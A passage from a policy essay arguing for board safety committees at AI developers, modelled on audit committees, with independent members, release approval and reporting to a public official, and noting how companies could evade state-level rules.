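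The same rule could help protect an inattentive board from lawsuits. Boeing's directors were vulnerable partly because they had no committee for aircraft safety. A committee that only heard reassuring presentations four times a year would have weakened the stockholders' case, but it might not have made the planes any safer.

A rule for startups would also miss Google and Meta, two of the largest developers. American companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them, so developers could avoid a state's rule by reincorporating in another state. A change to Delaware's law would already miss SpaceX, which now owns xAI and is incorporated in Texas. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to avoid, although exchange rules don't apply to private companies.

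The investors and founders who elect a typical startup's board would also control its safety committee. Because they lose money from the committee's decisions and can replace it, the committee is quite likely to do too little and unlikely to do too much.

The rules for financial audits suggest how to strengthen a safety committee. Members of a listed company's audit committee must be independent, and the committee hires the auditor, can engage its own advisers at the company's expense and must have a way to receive employees' complaints. A law on safety committees could also bar the company from releasing a model until the committee has recorded a decision, and require that a public official receive a copy. If the directors replaced a member soon after she voted no, the official would at least know what she had voted against.
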